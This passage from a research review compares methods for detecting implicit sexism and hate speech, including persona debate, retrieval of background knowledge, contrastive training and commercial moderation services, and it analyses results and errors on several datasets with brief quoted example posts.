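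The results for the smaller models are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.835 on misogyny without the first step and 0.293 with it. Minerva-7B scored 0.012 with it, although always answering yes would have given 0.25. Scores that low probably mean many answers were in a format the scoring program could not read.

### Whether the models of 2026 still over-flag

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Alaa Bazaid and Arkaitz Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They chose videos by topic, such as marriage, work and inheritance, so the harmless comments come from the same discussions as the sexist ones. Three native speakers of the dialect labelled each comment.

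GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 93 per cent of the comments that all three annotators called sexist and, depending on the prompt, between 18 and 23 per cent of those that none of them called sexist. These rates are almost the same as those of the detector in the worked example. The false alarm rate would presumably be lower on a whole platform, because most posts there are not about men and women. But a site that used the model on discussions like these, where 5 per cent of comments were sexist, could expect about four in five of its flags to be wrong.

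BERT-type classifiers that Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned on the Arabic comments made the opposite kind of error. They missed more of the sexist comments but flagged only 12 to 14 per cent of the unanimously harmless ones. This difference is barely visible in the overall scores. On the combined test, the better classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.771 and GPT-5.6 Terra had 0.799.

Bazaid and Zubiaga then sorted the errors by subject. In 89 cases GPT-5.6 Terra raised a false alarm and the classifiers did not. Thirty-five of these were religious advice about modesty, such as a comment telling another woman that wearing the hijab is an obligation, and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. In 73 cases the classifiers missed sexism that GPT-5.6 Terra detected. These included 21 generalisations about women inside a longer story and 20 comments that prescribed traditional roles or praised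 women for keeping to them. The language model was therefore better at detecting implicit and benevolent sexism, but it raised more false alarms. One person did the sorting, so the boundaries between these groups are approximate.

Some of the false alarms reflect disagreement between annotators. When only one of the three annotators called a comment sexist, the majority label is "not sexist", but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged more than half of these comments. On the Moroccan comments, it agreed more with the two annotators who applied the label freely than with the third, who applied it more sparingly. But all three annotators had judged 23 of the 35 pieces of religious advice not sexist, so disagreement does not explain those false alarms.

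Models of 2026 can therefore still be over-sensitive. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged between 1.14 and 1.49 times as many comments as the annotators did by majority vote, while Llama 3.1 70B flagged 2.4 times as many Italian tweets as were misogynous. Part of that gap comes from the test, because the Italian tweets were chosen to be confusing.

### Sending uncertain posts to a debate

One kind of system misses implicit sexism and another flags too much, so it makes sense to combine them. Alajmi and Pergola first run each post through a small classifier, a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on labelled posts. Its answer stands unless its confidence falls below a threshold, in which case the post goes to larger models that play six roles: a layperson, a linguist, a psychologist, a legal expert, a gender studies expert and a woman who has experienced sexism.

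Each persona gives a label, a reason and a confidence score. The personas then see one another's answers, must respond to at least one, and may change their own. Another step summarises the debate, and a judge model reads everything and decides. With six personas, this takes nine language model calls per post.

On level A of the SemEval task, better training raised the small model's macro-F1 from 0.782 to 0.899, and the debate then raised macro-F1 to 0.921. The debate seemed to help more with naming the kind of sexism, raising the score from 0.628 to 0.742 on level B and from 0.419 to 0.590 on level C. On the EXIST tweets, it raised F1 on the sexist class from 0.809 to 0.823, just above the best competitor of 2025.

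The results for individual kinds of sexism are less even. Alajmi and Pergola ran the debate twice, first with Qwen2.5-72B playing the personas and then with Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the F1 score for each kind of sexism.

| Kind of sexism | Level | Test posts | Small model alone | Debate, Qwen | Debate, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | B | 454 | 0.727 | 0.608 | 0.745 |
| Animosity | B | 333 | 0.563 | 0.663 | 0.519 |
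| Prejudiced discussion | B | 94 | 0.541 | 0.811 | 0.848 |
| Gender stereotypes | C | 119 | 0.556 | 0.735 | 0.724 |
| Backhanded compliments | C | 18 | 0.231 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| Condescending advice | C | 14 | 0.100 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Support for mistreating individual women | C | 21 | 0.408 | 0.069 | 0.188 |
| Support for discrimination against women | C | 73 | 0.238 | 0.152 | 0.198 |

The largest gains are on backhanded compliments and condescending advice, both implicit forms of sexism. Together they have only 32 test posts, but macro-F1 weights each type equally, so they account for more than four-fifths of the Llama version's gain on level C. Whether the debate helped with animosity as a whole depended on which model played the personas.

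The score for support for discrimination against women, the type closest to the hiring sentence, started low and got worse. Alajmi and Pergola explain that this type requires a fine distinction between endorsing discrimination and debating women's rights in good faith, and that the personas introduce views that don't match where the annotators drew the line. The two readings of the hiring sentence pose the same difficulty. But the level C test has no harmless posts, so the lost points come from confusing this type with other kinds of sexism. The system may also do better on the hiring sentence than this row suggests, because the personas' prompts include a very similar sentence as a worked example, labelled sexist: "She got promoted because they needed 'more women in leadership.'"

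The method works only if the small classifier gives low confidence scores to the posts it gets wrong, because it would never send the debate an implicit post that it mislabeled with high confidence. Alajmi and Pergola adjust the scores to match how often the classifier is right, but for a yes-or-no question this does not change which posts rank as least certain. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models' confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Their best measure scored between 0.64 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 or more on the easier ToxiGen.

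Alajmi and Pergola give one example in which the small model wrongly flagged a remark about someone's looks, and the personas cleared it in debate because it attacked appearance rather than gender. Llama3 gave much the same reason when it wrongly cleared the Italian comment about an anorexic liar, so this reasoning can lead to a correct or an incorrect verdict. The judge writes a justification for every verdict, but Alajmi and Pergola scored only the labels.

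## Supplying the knowledge a warrant depends on

The personas in Alajmi and Pergola's debate can only pool what their language models already know. Pooling this knowledge would not have helped Llama3 with the Italian comment comparing a singer to Moana Pozzi, which it interpreted as a remark about singing. Reasoning alone could have ruled out that interpretation, since the comment says that Pozzi did not sing, but it would not have led to the right one.

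### A fact and an attitude

To see the insult, a reader needs to know that Pozzi was a porn actress and to recognize the attitude that a woman who does sex work deserves contempt. The comment leaves out both. In Toulmin's terms, the fact belongs to the grounds and the attitude is the warrant.

The attitude is common, so it probably appears many times in a language model's training data. But the fact cannot be worked out from the comment, and even an intelligent reader from another country would need to be told who Pozzi was. Muti and colleagues suggested adding outside knowledge to the posts. They expected that a model with information about Pozzi would have recognised the comparison as an insult, but did not test this. Two years later, Crescenzi and colleagues built a system that looks up such facts.

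### The headline above the comment

The easiest knowledge to add is the article that a comment replies to. ImplicIT-Mis keeps that article, so Crescenzi and colleagues could prompt Llama-3.1-8B about each comment with and without the headline, using instructions in both Italian and English.

| Language of the prompt | Recall, comment alone | Recall, comment and headline |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.838 | 0.865 |
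| English | 0.771 | 0.891 |

The headline added about 30 comments with the Italian prompt and 134 with the English one. Part of this may be due to wording, because changing only the language of the instructions changed recall by 75 comments when there were no headlines.

A headline can also narrow down what a remark means. The prompts include the hiring sentence as a worked example, under a headline about tax relief for firms that hire unemployed women. In that context nobody has proposed dropping a five-year experience rule, so the innocent reading from the meeting has much less support. Someone could still make the remark out of worry that firms would hire for the tax break and not on merit.

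Context can reveal that a post is harmless, not just that it is hateful. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) cites a study by Menini and colleagues in which annotators labelled 18 per cent of posts abusive without the surrounding conversation and 10 per cent with it. ImplicIT-Mis can't show this effect because it has no harmless comments.

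### Wikipedia, a slang dictionary and two feminist books

Headlines seldom explain who the people they mention are, so Crescenzi and colleagues used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a reference source and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. They tried three sources separately.

| Source | What it contains | What it should help with | Italian comments with a match | English posts with a match |
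|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Pages on people, feminism, femicide and violence against women, with a live search as a fallback | Names and events | 87.4% | 3.4% |
| Slang | Wiktionary's slang entries | Informal and derogatory words | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Feminist literature | Kate Manne's *Down Girl* and *Gender Hate Online*, a collection edited by Debbie Ging and Eugenia Siapera | Ideas such as victim blaming | 29.6% | 40.8% |

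The Wikipedia search has the most steps:

1. A program picks out names from the comment and its headline, and joins first names to surnames where they appear close together.
2. It fetches the matching pages and scores each sentence, with three points for mentioning the name, two for containing a keyword such as "victim" or "woman", and one for being among the first three sentences of the page.
3. It keeps up to eight sentences per page and up to three pages per name.
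4. It drops any sentence that is not similar enough to the comment. Similarity here is the cosine between two vectors, as in BERTScore, and the sentence needs more than 0.3.

Crescenzi and colleagues do not report a result for the Pozzi comment, but their method could fail on it. The comment gives only a surname, which other people share, so the program might find the wrong page. If it found the right one, the opening sentence, which presumably gives Pozzi's profession, would score four points and probably pass the third step. The last step would then compare that sentence with a comment about singing and might drop it as irrelevant.

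The slang search matches individual words. When a word has several meanings, it keeps the ones Wiktionary marks as vulgar, derogatory or offensive. A harmless post containing the Italian word for "whale" could therefore reach the model with only an insulting definition attached. From the books, the program takes the two most similar two-sentence passages, if their similarity exceeds 0.6.

Some of the worked examples in the prompts demonstrate the use of evidence poorly. In one, the post complains that women dress like the actress Sydney Sweeney and then object to being sexualised. The accompanying Wikipedia text lists her films and award nominations but does not mention her clothes. The example's answer, that dressing provocatively invites sexualisation, does not use anything from that text.

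### Recall rose in Italian and fell in English

| Added to the prompt | ImplicIT-Mis | SBIC+ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (headline only, for ImplicIT-Mis) | 0.891 | 0.966 |
| Wikipedia | 0.88 | 0.962 |
| Slang | 0.916 | 0.806 |
| Feminist literature | 0.923 | 0.723 |

The first Italian figure comes from an English prompt, but the Wikipedia figure comes from an Italian one. When both prompts were in Italian, Wikipedia raised recall from 0.865 to 0.883, a difference of about 20 comments. This is probably the fairest comparison, because the two prompts share three worked examples.

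The retrieved text probably does not explain all of the larger gains from slang and literature. With the headline alone, the model missed 11 per cent of all comments. The slang dictionary had an entry for only about 109 of the 1,120 comments, of which the model had presumably missed about 12, yet recall rose by 28 comments. The books matched about 332 comments, of which the model would have missed about 36. Recall rose by 36, so the passages would have had to correct every miss. Unless the matched comments were much harder than the rest, some of the gain must have come from the prompts, which had different instructions and fewer worked examples.

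Crescenzi and colleagues conclude from the English results that SBIC+ requires less outside knowledge. That would explain why retrieval did not help there, but not why adding passages from literature cut recall by 24 points. The books matched only 41 per cent of the English posts, so if the passages alone caused the drop, they would have had to cause wrong answers on about six in ten of the matched posts. The prompt may be responsible here too, since the English Wikipedia prompt, which keeps much of the original format, barely changed the score.

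The model may also have become stricter, which would reduce false alarms, but SBIC+ has no harmless posts to test that.

Another reason for doubt is that Wikipedia raised the one-billion-parameter Llama's Italian recall from 0.754 to 0.949, above the best result of the model eight times its size. This again suggests that the smaller model tends to answer yes.

### Explanations improved but stayed weak

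The faithfulness ratings are better evidence, because answering yes to everything does not raise them. Two of the researchers rated the explanations from 0 to 2, and their guidelines illustrate the scale with the joke about a wife's pet name, "sandwich making machine". An explanation that the name reduces women to domestic labour scores 2, one that calls the name disrespectful to the wife scores 1, and one that finds no generalisation about women scores 0.

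| Added to the prompt | Italian explanations | Faithfulness | Share preferred | English explanations | Faithfulness | Share preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (headline only, for Italian) | 100 | 0.590 | 21.5% | 100 | 1.345 | 46.0% |
| Wikipedia | 97 | 0.659 | 23.7% | 18 | 1.083 | 36.1% |
| Slang | 47 | 0.765 | 25.5% | 92 | 1.304 | 50.0% |
| Feminist literature | 87 | 0.925 | 40.8% | 93 | 1.360 | 53.8% |

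In Italian, literature raised faithfulness by more than half. The difference between all the retrieval explanations and the plain ones was small but statistically significant. In English, the difference was not significant.

The best Italian average is still below 1. With literature, the model found 92 per cent of the misogynous comments in the corpus, but its explanations for the sample earned only 46 per cent of the available points. A moderation team that looked only at recall would miss this weakness in the explanations.

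The gain would also shrink outside the sample, because the sample favours comments with plenty of retrieved material. The books matched 87 of the sample's 100 Italian comments but only three in ten across the corpus, so the model would have no passage to draw on for the other seven in ten.

The researchers also chose the explanation they liked best for each post, without knowing which system had written it. Two raters each judged 100 posts per language, making 200 choices in each language.

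| | Only retrieval explanations chosen | Only the plain explanation chosen | Tie between them | All rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 88 | 18 | 33 | 61 |
| English | 86 | 27 | 68 | 19 |

These counts overstate the preference for retrieval, because raters had more retrieval explanations to choose from. A typical Italian comment had 2.3 retrieval explanations and one plain one, so choosing at random would favour retrieval by more than two to one. The actual ratio was almost five to one in Italian and about three to one in English, so raters did prefer retrieval. They agreed poorly on preferences, with a kappa of 0.286 for Italian and 0.333 for English. In three out of ten Italian choices, the rater thought every explanation was wrong.

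### When the retrieved text fits and when it only matches

Retrieval worked as intended in one case. In November 2023 an Italian student, Giulia Cecchettin, was murdered by her ex-boyfriend, and her sister Elena publicly blamed a patriarchal culture. Under a post proposing Elena as woman of the year, someone commented that silence is dignified and that the show must go on. Without retrieval, the model wrote that women are exploited to attract audiences. Given the Wikipedia page on the murder, it wrote that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified, which is much closer to what the comment implied.

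Crescenzi and colleagues then counted the errors that retrieval had fixed, using the seven types from the 2024 study, and found 21 in Italian and nine in English. Only one, in English, was a missing reference, the error in the Pozzi comment. Their table of examples also lists the Cecchettin comment as a missing reference, although the Italian count has no such case. So there are at most a couple of documented cases in which retrieval supplied a missing reference. They also looked only at posts where retrieval had done better, so the count leaves out any errors that retrieval introduced.

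One of the fixes is debatable. Under a headline about Elena Cecchettin's speech, a commenter wrote "If only patriarchy existed". Without literature, the explanation was that patriarchy protects women from femicide, the killing of women because they are women. With literature, it was that patriarchy is positive and desirable. The researchers preferred the second explanation, but the first is arguably closer to a warrant because it gives a reason why the commenter might wish for patriarchy.

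In other cases the search matched a word in the post but returned text unrelated to the post's meaning. One commenter, replying to a post about a woman who covers up at night for safety, wrote that men need only say one wrong word to get beaten up, which brushes aside women's fear of male violence. The slang search returned an entry for an expression meaning to bare one's breasts, which had similar wording but nothing to do with his point. The worked examples have the same flaw. One pairs the comment blaming a girl's rape on drink and drugs with a passage listing the variables in a study of rape reports, which mentions "drugs or alcohol" but doesn't discuss victim blaming.

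### Letting a language model write the background

A large model is trained on a good deal of text about public figures, so it might be able to write the background itself. Brook and Markov had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash do this for the tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus and the memes in MAMI. They prompted it for neutral information about people, events and implied meanings, and left hate speech out of the prompt so that the background would not give away the label. A small classifier then labeled each tweet or meme using its content and the background.

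Both collections contain harmless posts. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten runs.

| What the classifier received | Tweets: hateful or not | Tweets: kind of hate | Memes: misogynous or not | Memes: kind of misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Post and Wikipedia summaries of the names in it | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Post and entries from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
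| Post and Gemini's background, as one text | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Post and Gemini's background, as separate vectors | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Background fused with the post inside the language model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Post rewritten by Gemini to include the background | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| No classifier: Gemini labels the post itself | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

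Background helped most when the classifier received it as a separate vector. The typical tweet has 17 tokens and its background has 78, so the background can outweigh the tweet when the two are joined. On tweets, the best method scored three points higher than using the post alone, but only one point higher than using ConceptNet. It did better on memes, though asking Gemini directly worked slightly better for the yes-or-no question.

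Brook and Markov found that looking up names in Wikipedia lowered every score, although Jessica Lin had reported in 2022 that it raised macro-F1 by ten points in binary classification of the same kind of tweets.

Brook and Markov also compared the errors of the best method with those of the classifier that saw only the post. With background, the classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without it. Some of these were short and openly violent, and a long, calm description apparently diluted the threat. The background also caused 187 new false alarms. One was a tweet warning people against joining a far-right movement. The background described the movement's hateful ideas, and the classifier attributed them to the person who posted the warning. Brook and Markov blame such errors partly on having asked Gemini to relate the background to hate speech, which contradicts their description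 of the prompt as neutral.

Models that write their own background can also fail on the kind of reference that makes the Pozzi comment hard. One meme shows the comedian Bill Cosby beside a joke about a drink, alluding to drugging women to assault them. Gemini mistook him for a character from the sitcom *Family Matters* and described the meme as a warning against overindulgence, and the classifier cleared it. Retrieval can return the wrong Wikipedia page, but Gemini's background was a plausible invention with no source for a moderator to check.

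### Looking up known stereotypes

In *Unveiling Stereotypes*, Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues supplied attitudes instead of facts. They started with 3,578 Italian tweets in which annotators had marked the group under attack and written out the implied stereotype. They put part of this corpus into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. For example, a tweet about "180 thousand" illegal immigrants a year links to the group "immigrants", the stereotype "invading Italy" and the broader type "are invaders".

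For each new tweet, a program looked up the group, randomly chose up to 20 of the stereotypes recorded for it, and added them to the prompt. Three small models then wrote the stereotype behind the tweet. The table compares their answers with the annotators' answers, using BERTScore for all the test tweets and ratings by three people for 50 of them. The ratings are rescaled and averaged over the three.

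| Model | BERTScore without the graph | BERTScore with it | Human rating without the graph | Human rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.521 | 0.596 | 0.354 | 0.434 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.571 | 0.618 | 0.366 | 0.509 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.573 | 0.608 | 0.302 | 0.476 |

All three models improved on both measures. But the added stereotypes came from the same corpus as the reference answers and were written by the same annotators, so a model could improve its scores by copying one from the list. Copying a random entry would have been a useful baseline, but Cuccarini and colleagues do not report one. They also gave the program the correct group for each tweet, which a real system would have to work out.

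In their error analysis, the models often misidentified whom a tweet was attacking. One tweet accused the financier George Soros of paying for an immigrant "invasion". A model using the graph wrote that Soros funds the invasion, which repeats the tweet, while the annotators had written that migrants want to invade Italy. When a group had many recorded stereotypes, the models sometimes strung several together. They also took ironic tweets literally, with or without the graph. For a tweet that mocked a talk show for welcoming foreigners, both versions gave "foreigners are welcome" as the stereotype.

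The graph can't help explain the Pozzi comment either, since it stores beliefs about groups, not facts about individuals. For the hiring sentence, a similar graph about women could contain "women are less qualified" along with beliefs about driving and football, and the model would still have to choose the one that fits.

### Sorting posts by the help they need

Looking things up takes time and can add noise, so Wang and colleagues sort posts first. A small BERT model, trained on only 15 labelled examples, decides whether a post is shallow, targeted or context-dependent, and each kind gets different treatment:

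- **Shallow posts** go to another small BERT model, which labels them in a few hundredths of a second.
- **Targeted posts** go to a large language model, which explains what they refer to without judging whether they are hateful. A BERT model then labels the post and the explanation together.
- **Context-dependent posts** go to a large model that guesses the missing situation and then gives a verdict. It follows a "playbook" of rules, which the model wrote beforehand by labelling ten example posts, criticising its own answers and revising the rules.

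The large model was GPT-4 for English and DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese. The table gives accuracy on four datasets, alongside results for GPT-4 alone and for a competing system in which language models debate each difficult post.

| Dataset | GPT-4 alone | Rival system | Sorting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (English) | 75.4% | 79.6% | 82.3% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (English) | 64.5% | 66.9% | 69.6% |
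| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 71.9% | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 82.9% | 80.4% | 91.3% |

The sorting system had the highest accuracy on all four datasets, but the competing system had a higher F1 on hateful posts in the Implicit Hate Corpus (74.0 against 71.5) and State_ToxiCN (80.8 against 73.0).

Sorting posts mostly saves time. When Wang and colleagues sent shallow posts through the slow context step, accuracy on those posts rose on three of the four datasets, including from 81.6 to 88.8 per cent on SBIC, but each post then took seconds or tens of seconds. The sorting system took 1.84 seconds per SBIC post, compared with 6.40 for the rival system. Sorting errors had little effect, since using human-assigned categories raised overall accuracy on SBIC by only 0.6 points.

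Targeted posts benefited from separate treatment. On SBIC, accuracy was 84.5 per cent with the explanations, 81.6 with the context step and 66.6 with a small BERT model alone. The explanations may not account for all of the gain, because the targeted route also trained its classifier on the unlabelled test posts. A moderator could do the same only by collecting a batch of posts before judging any of them.

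The choice of large model mattered more. Replacing GPT-4 with Llama3-8B lowered accuracy on SBIC from 82.3 to 69.1 per cent. Crescenzi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single model about the size of Llama3-8B, so retrieval might work better, or be less necessary, with a stronger model.

For context-dependent posts, the system generates a situation when none is given. This is risky for the hiring sentence, because the verdict would depend on whether the model happened to generate a situation in which a firm is about to drop its five-year rule. A headline, when available, shows what the writer was replying to.

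In one failure, the system labelled as harmless a Chinese comment about a woman's quick promotion, which said "she must really know how to communicate with male bosses". Wang and colleagues attribute the error to positive workplace words such as "promotion". The comment names nobody to look up, and what it leaves unstated is the familiar insinuation that women get promoted through sex. That idea was almost certainly in DeepSeek-V3's training data, but the system still failed to detect it here.

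## Whether written-out implications help classifiers and moderators

Writing out an implication takes work, whether a person or a language model does it. It is worthwhile if it helps a classifier label unfamiliar posts or helps a moderator judge a post faster or more accurately. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

### Pulling a post towards its implied statement

A classifier can do well on one corpus by learning cues peculiar to that corpus. In *Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection using Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Park and Han (2022) fine-tuned BERT on the Implicit Hate Corpus and got an F1 of 0.777 on other tweets from the same source. The same model scored 0.568 on SBIC and 0.531 on DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. Scores on a dataset the model did not see in training are therefore better evidence that it has learned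 something general.

Kim and colleagues noticed that posts worded very differently often imply the same thing. Their method, ImpCon, uses the recorded implications to bring such posts together. It is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar vectors to texts that belong together and dissimilar vectors to the rest. Here each hateful post belongs with its implied statement. For post *i*, training tries to reduce this loss:

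*Lᵢ = −log [ exp(hᵢ · pᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(hᵢ · tₖ / τ) ]*

The vector *hᵢ* represents the post and *pᵢ* its implied statement. The vectors *tₖ* represent every other text in the batch (the small group of texts the model processes at once), including *pᵢ*. All the vectors have length one, so each product is a cosine similarity. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when the post is much closer to its own implied statement than to any other text in the batch.

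Suppose τ is 0.5 and the hiring sentence has a similarity of 0.2 to "women are less qualified", 0.6 to a harmless post about hiring, and 0.1 to a third text. The loss is 1.40. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34. A sneer that a colleague was promoted to make up the numbers might have the same recorded implication, and training would then increase the similarity of both messages to that implication.

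The training objective is a weighted sum of this loss and the usual classification loss. Harmless posts have no implied statement, so Kim and colleagues paired each one with a copy in which a program had replaced 30 per cent of the words with synonyms.

With ImpCon, the score of BERT trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus rose from 0.568 to 0.607 on SBIC and from 0.531 to 0.579 on DynaHate. Its score on the Implicit Hate Corpus barely changed, and the gains closed about a fifth of the gap between that score and the other two. When BERT was trained on SBIC, it gained only 0.018 on the Implicit Hate Corpus and 0.009 on DynaHate. Kim and colleagues suggest that these gains were smaller because SBIC labels posts as offensive in a broad sense, and many of its offensive posts have no recorded implication.

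When BERT was trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus and tested on SBIC posts, ImpCon helped mainly by reducing false alarms. It cut the share of harmless posts flagged from 35 to 26 per cent, but raised recall only from 47 to 49 per cent. Fewer false alarms are useful, but a method that mainly taught the model to recognise hidden insults should have raised recall more. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining misses concern groups that rarely appear in the training data, such as people with anorexia.

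### A comparison from 2026

ImpCon pushes a post away from every text in the batch except its own implied statement, even from posts that imply the same thing. Muhamad and Sari (2026) proposed a more selective method, ImpSH, in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*. For each post, ImpSH picks one post with the opposite label that is slightly further away than the implied statement, and pushes only that one away. For the hiring sentence, the post it picks might be a harmless remark about job requirements.

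They compared ImpSH with plain training, ImpCon and two methods that need no implied statements. One of the two groups similar posts with the same label, and the other is a version of ImpSH that uses only synonym copies. HateBERT is a version of BERT already trained on abusive posts. The table gives macro-F1 on unseen datasets, averaged over four runs. IHC stands for the Implicit Hate Corpus.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Plain | ImpCon | ImpSH | Grouping | Synonyms only |
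|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IHC | SBIC | 0.569 | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.652 | 0.592 |
| BERT | IHC | DynaHate | 0.533 | 0.579 | 0.592 | 0.591 | 0.548 |
| HateBERT | IHC | SBIC | 0.588 | 0.639 | 0.650 | 0.635 | 0.582 |
| HateBERT | IHC | DynaHate | 0.548 | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.577 | 0.548 |
| BERT | SBIC | IHC | 0.597 | 0.614 | 0.618 | 0.625 | 0.584 |
| BERT | SBIC | DynaHate | 0.603 | 0.612 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
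| HateBERT | SBIC | IHC | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.593 | 0.600 |
| HateBERT | SBIC | DynaHate | 0.602 | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.594 | 0.606 |

On average, ImpSH scored 0.035 higher than plain training and ImpCon scored 0.028 higher. Synonym copies alone added less than 0.005, so the implied statements contribute something. But grouping similar posts added 0.032, so a classifier can get about the same benefit without anyone writing out the implied statements.

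The differences between the better methods are also close in size to the variation between runs. In four runs of ImpSH with HateBERT, trained on SBIC and tested on the Implicit Hate Corpus, the score ranged from 0.584 to 0.628, while the average gain over plain training was 0.016. Muhamad and Sari call the gains over strong contrastive methods modest and inconsistent. No score in the table exceeds 0.652.

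### Filling in the steps before training

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) suspected that recorded implications are poor training material because they skip steps, so in *HARE* the researchers had GPT-3.5 write the missing ones.

One prompt asked GPT-3.5 whether a post was offensive and had it explain its answer step by step. The other also gave it the target group and the recorded implication, and asked how the post leads to that implication. For the hiring sentence, a good answer to the second prompt would include the premise that hiring more women would lower standards.

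Yang and colleagues then trained five smaller models to write the label followed by the explanation. They kept an explanation only if GPT-3.5 reached the correct label from it. The table gives F1 on the hateful class, averaged over the five models.

| What the model learned to write | SBIC | Implicit Hate Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.834 | 0.713 |
| Label, target group and recorded implication | 0.842 | 0.715 |
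| Label and GPT-3.5's own explanation | 0.857 | 0.739 |
| Label and GPT-3.5's steps to the recorded implication | 0.857 | 0.747 |

Recorded implications added less than 0.01 on either corpus, while explanations with the steps filled in added between 0.023 and 0.034. Showing GPT-3.5 the recorded implication made little difference on SBIC but helped slightly on the Implicit Hate Corpus. The smaller models outperformed GPT-3.5, their teacher model, which scored only 0.818 and 0.657 when it labelled the posts directly.

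The gains were larger on unseen data. Flan-T5-large, one of the five models, was trained on SBIC and tested on DynaHate. Its F1 was 0.674 both with labels alone and with the recorded implications, but about 0.75 with either kind of explanation. Accuracy rose less, from 64 per cent to 68 or 70, so some of the rise in F1 may come from a greater tendency to flag posts. Yang and colleagues read a sample of errors and found that the models had become over-sensitive to potentially harmful terms.

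Because the models write the label first, the explanation cannot affect the label they give a new post. Any benefit must come from what the models learned in training. Muti and colleagues, by contrast, prompted for the warrant before the label.

The filter also checked only GPT-3.5's label, so an explanation with the right label but a doubtful reason could enter the training data. One SBIC joke says that white people keep pets because they can no longer own people. The annotators recorded that it implies black people are inferior or should be slaves, while GPT-3.5 explained that it stereotypes white people and makes light of slavery. Yang and colleagues present GPT-3.5's explanation as an improvement on the human annotation. It may be a fair second reading, but its target is different. They had GPT-4 grade the explanations, with no human raters.

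### What commercial services give a moderator

Many platforms buy moderation from other companies. The five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested return scores for categories of harm, and the platform chooses the score above which it acts. A moderator who receives such a score learns that the post may be harmful but not what it implies.

Hartmann and colleagues ran the tests between March and August 2024, so current versions of the tested systems may do better. The table shows errors on two collections, each balanced between hateful and harmless posts. One of them, ToxiGen, is partly machine-written, and its hate speech is mostly implicit.

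| Service | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 25% | 13% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 53% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 42% | 32% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 55% | 22% |

OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33 per cent on ToxiGen is probably a mistake, because the reported accuracy of 70.3 per cent is consistent with a miss rate of about 54 per cent, which is similar to OpenAI's result on SBIC. On two collections of mostly explicit hate speech, the services missed between 2 and 28 per cent.

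Part of the problem is the choice of threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one 83 per cent of the time, yet it missed three-quarters of the hateful posts at the threshold used in the test. A platform could catch more by lowering the threshold, but it would also flag more harmless posts.

To find out why the services missed posts, two of the researchers read roughly a thousand of them, taken from ToxiGen and a collection of openly hateful posts. They attributed between 19 and 28 per cent of each service's misses to implicit hate. In another 8 to 15 per cent, the writer referred to the group indirectly. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" also pushed scores towards harmless, so the services are likely to miss a compliment that belittles someone.

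### Showing explanations to people

In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 American crowd workers to act as moderators and judge the same 30 posts from SBIC. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten only looked toxic. One of the subtly toxic posts was "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!", which implies that the woman addressed could not have written the program herself.

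The workers fell into four groups. One saw no explanation, and another saw only which group of people the post might target. The other two saw a sentence on what the post implied or why it was harmless, written by experts for one group and by GPT-3.5 for the other.

The table gives the share of correct judgements. The figures for workers with no explanation are the figures for workers with expert explanations minus the gains that Zhang and colleagues report.

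| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations that were right | Workers with no explanation | Workers with GPT-3.5's explanations | Workers with experts' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Only look toxic | 90% | 72.4% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| All 30 | 83% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

Expert explanations helped by 7 or 8 points on both kinds of difficult post. GPT-3.5's explanations seem to have made no difference on the subtly toxic ones. The abstract reports a gain of 2.4 points there, which does not fit the other figures, but even that is much smaller than the gain from expert explanations. GPT-3.5 had explained four of the ten posts incorrectly.

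Even when shown correct explanations, workers misjudged more than a third of the subtly toxic posts, so they evidently did not just copy the explanations. The harmless posts were also an easy test, since the only thing in several of them that might seem toxic was swearing, as in a complaint about a rainy autumn. None was a fair criticism that resembles a familiar stereotype, like the remark in favour of the five-year rule.

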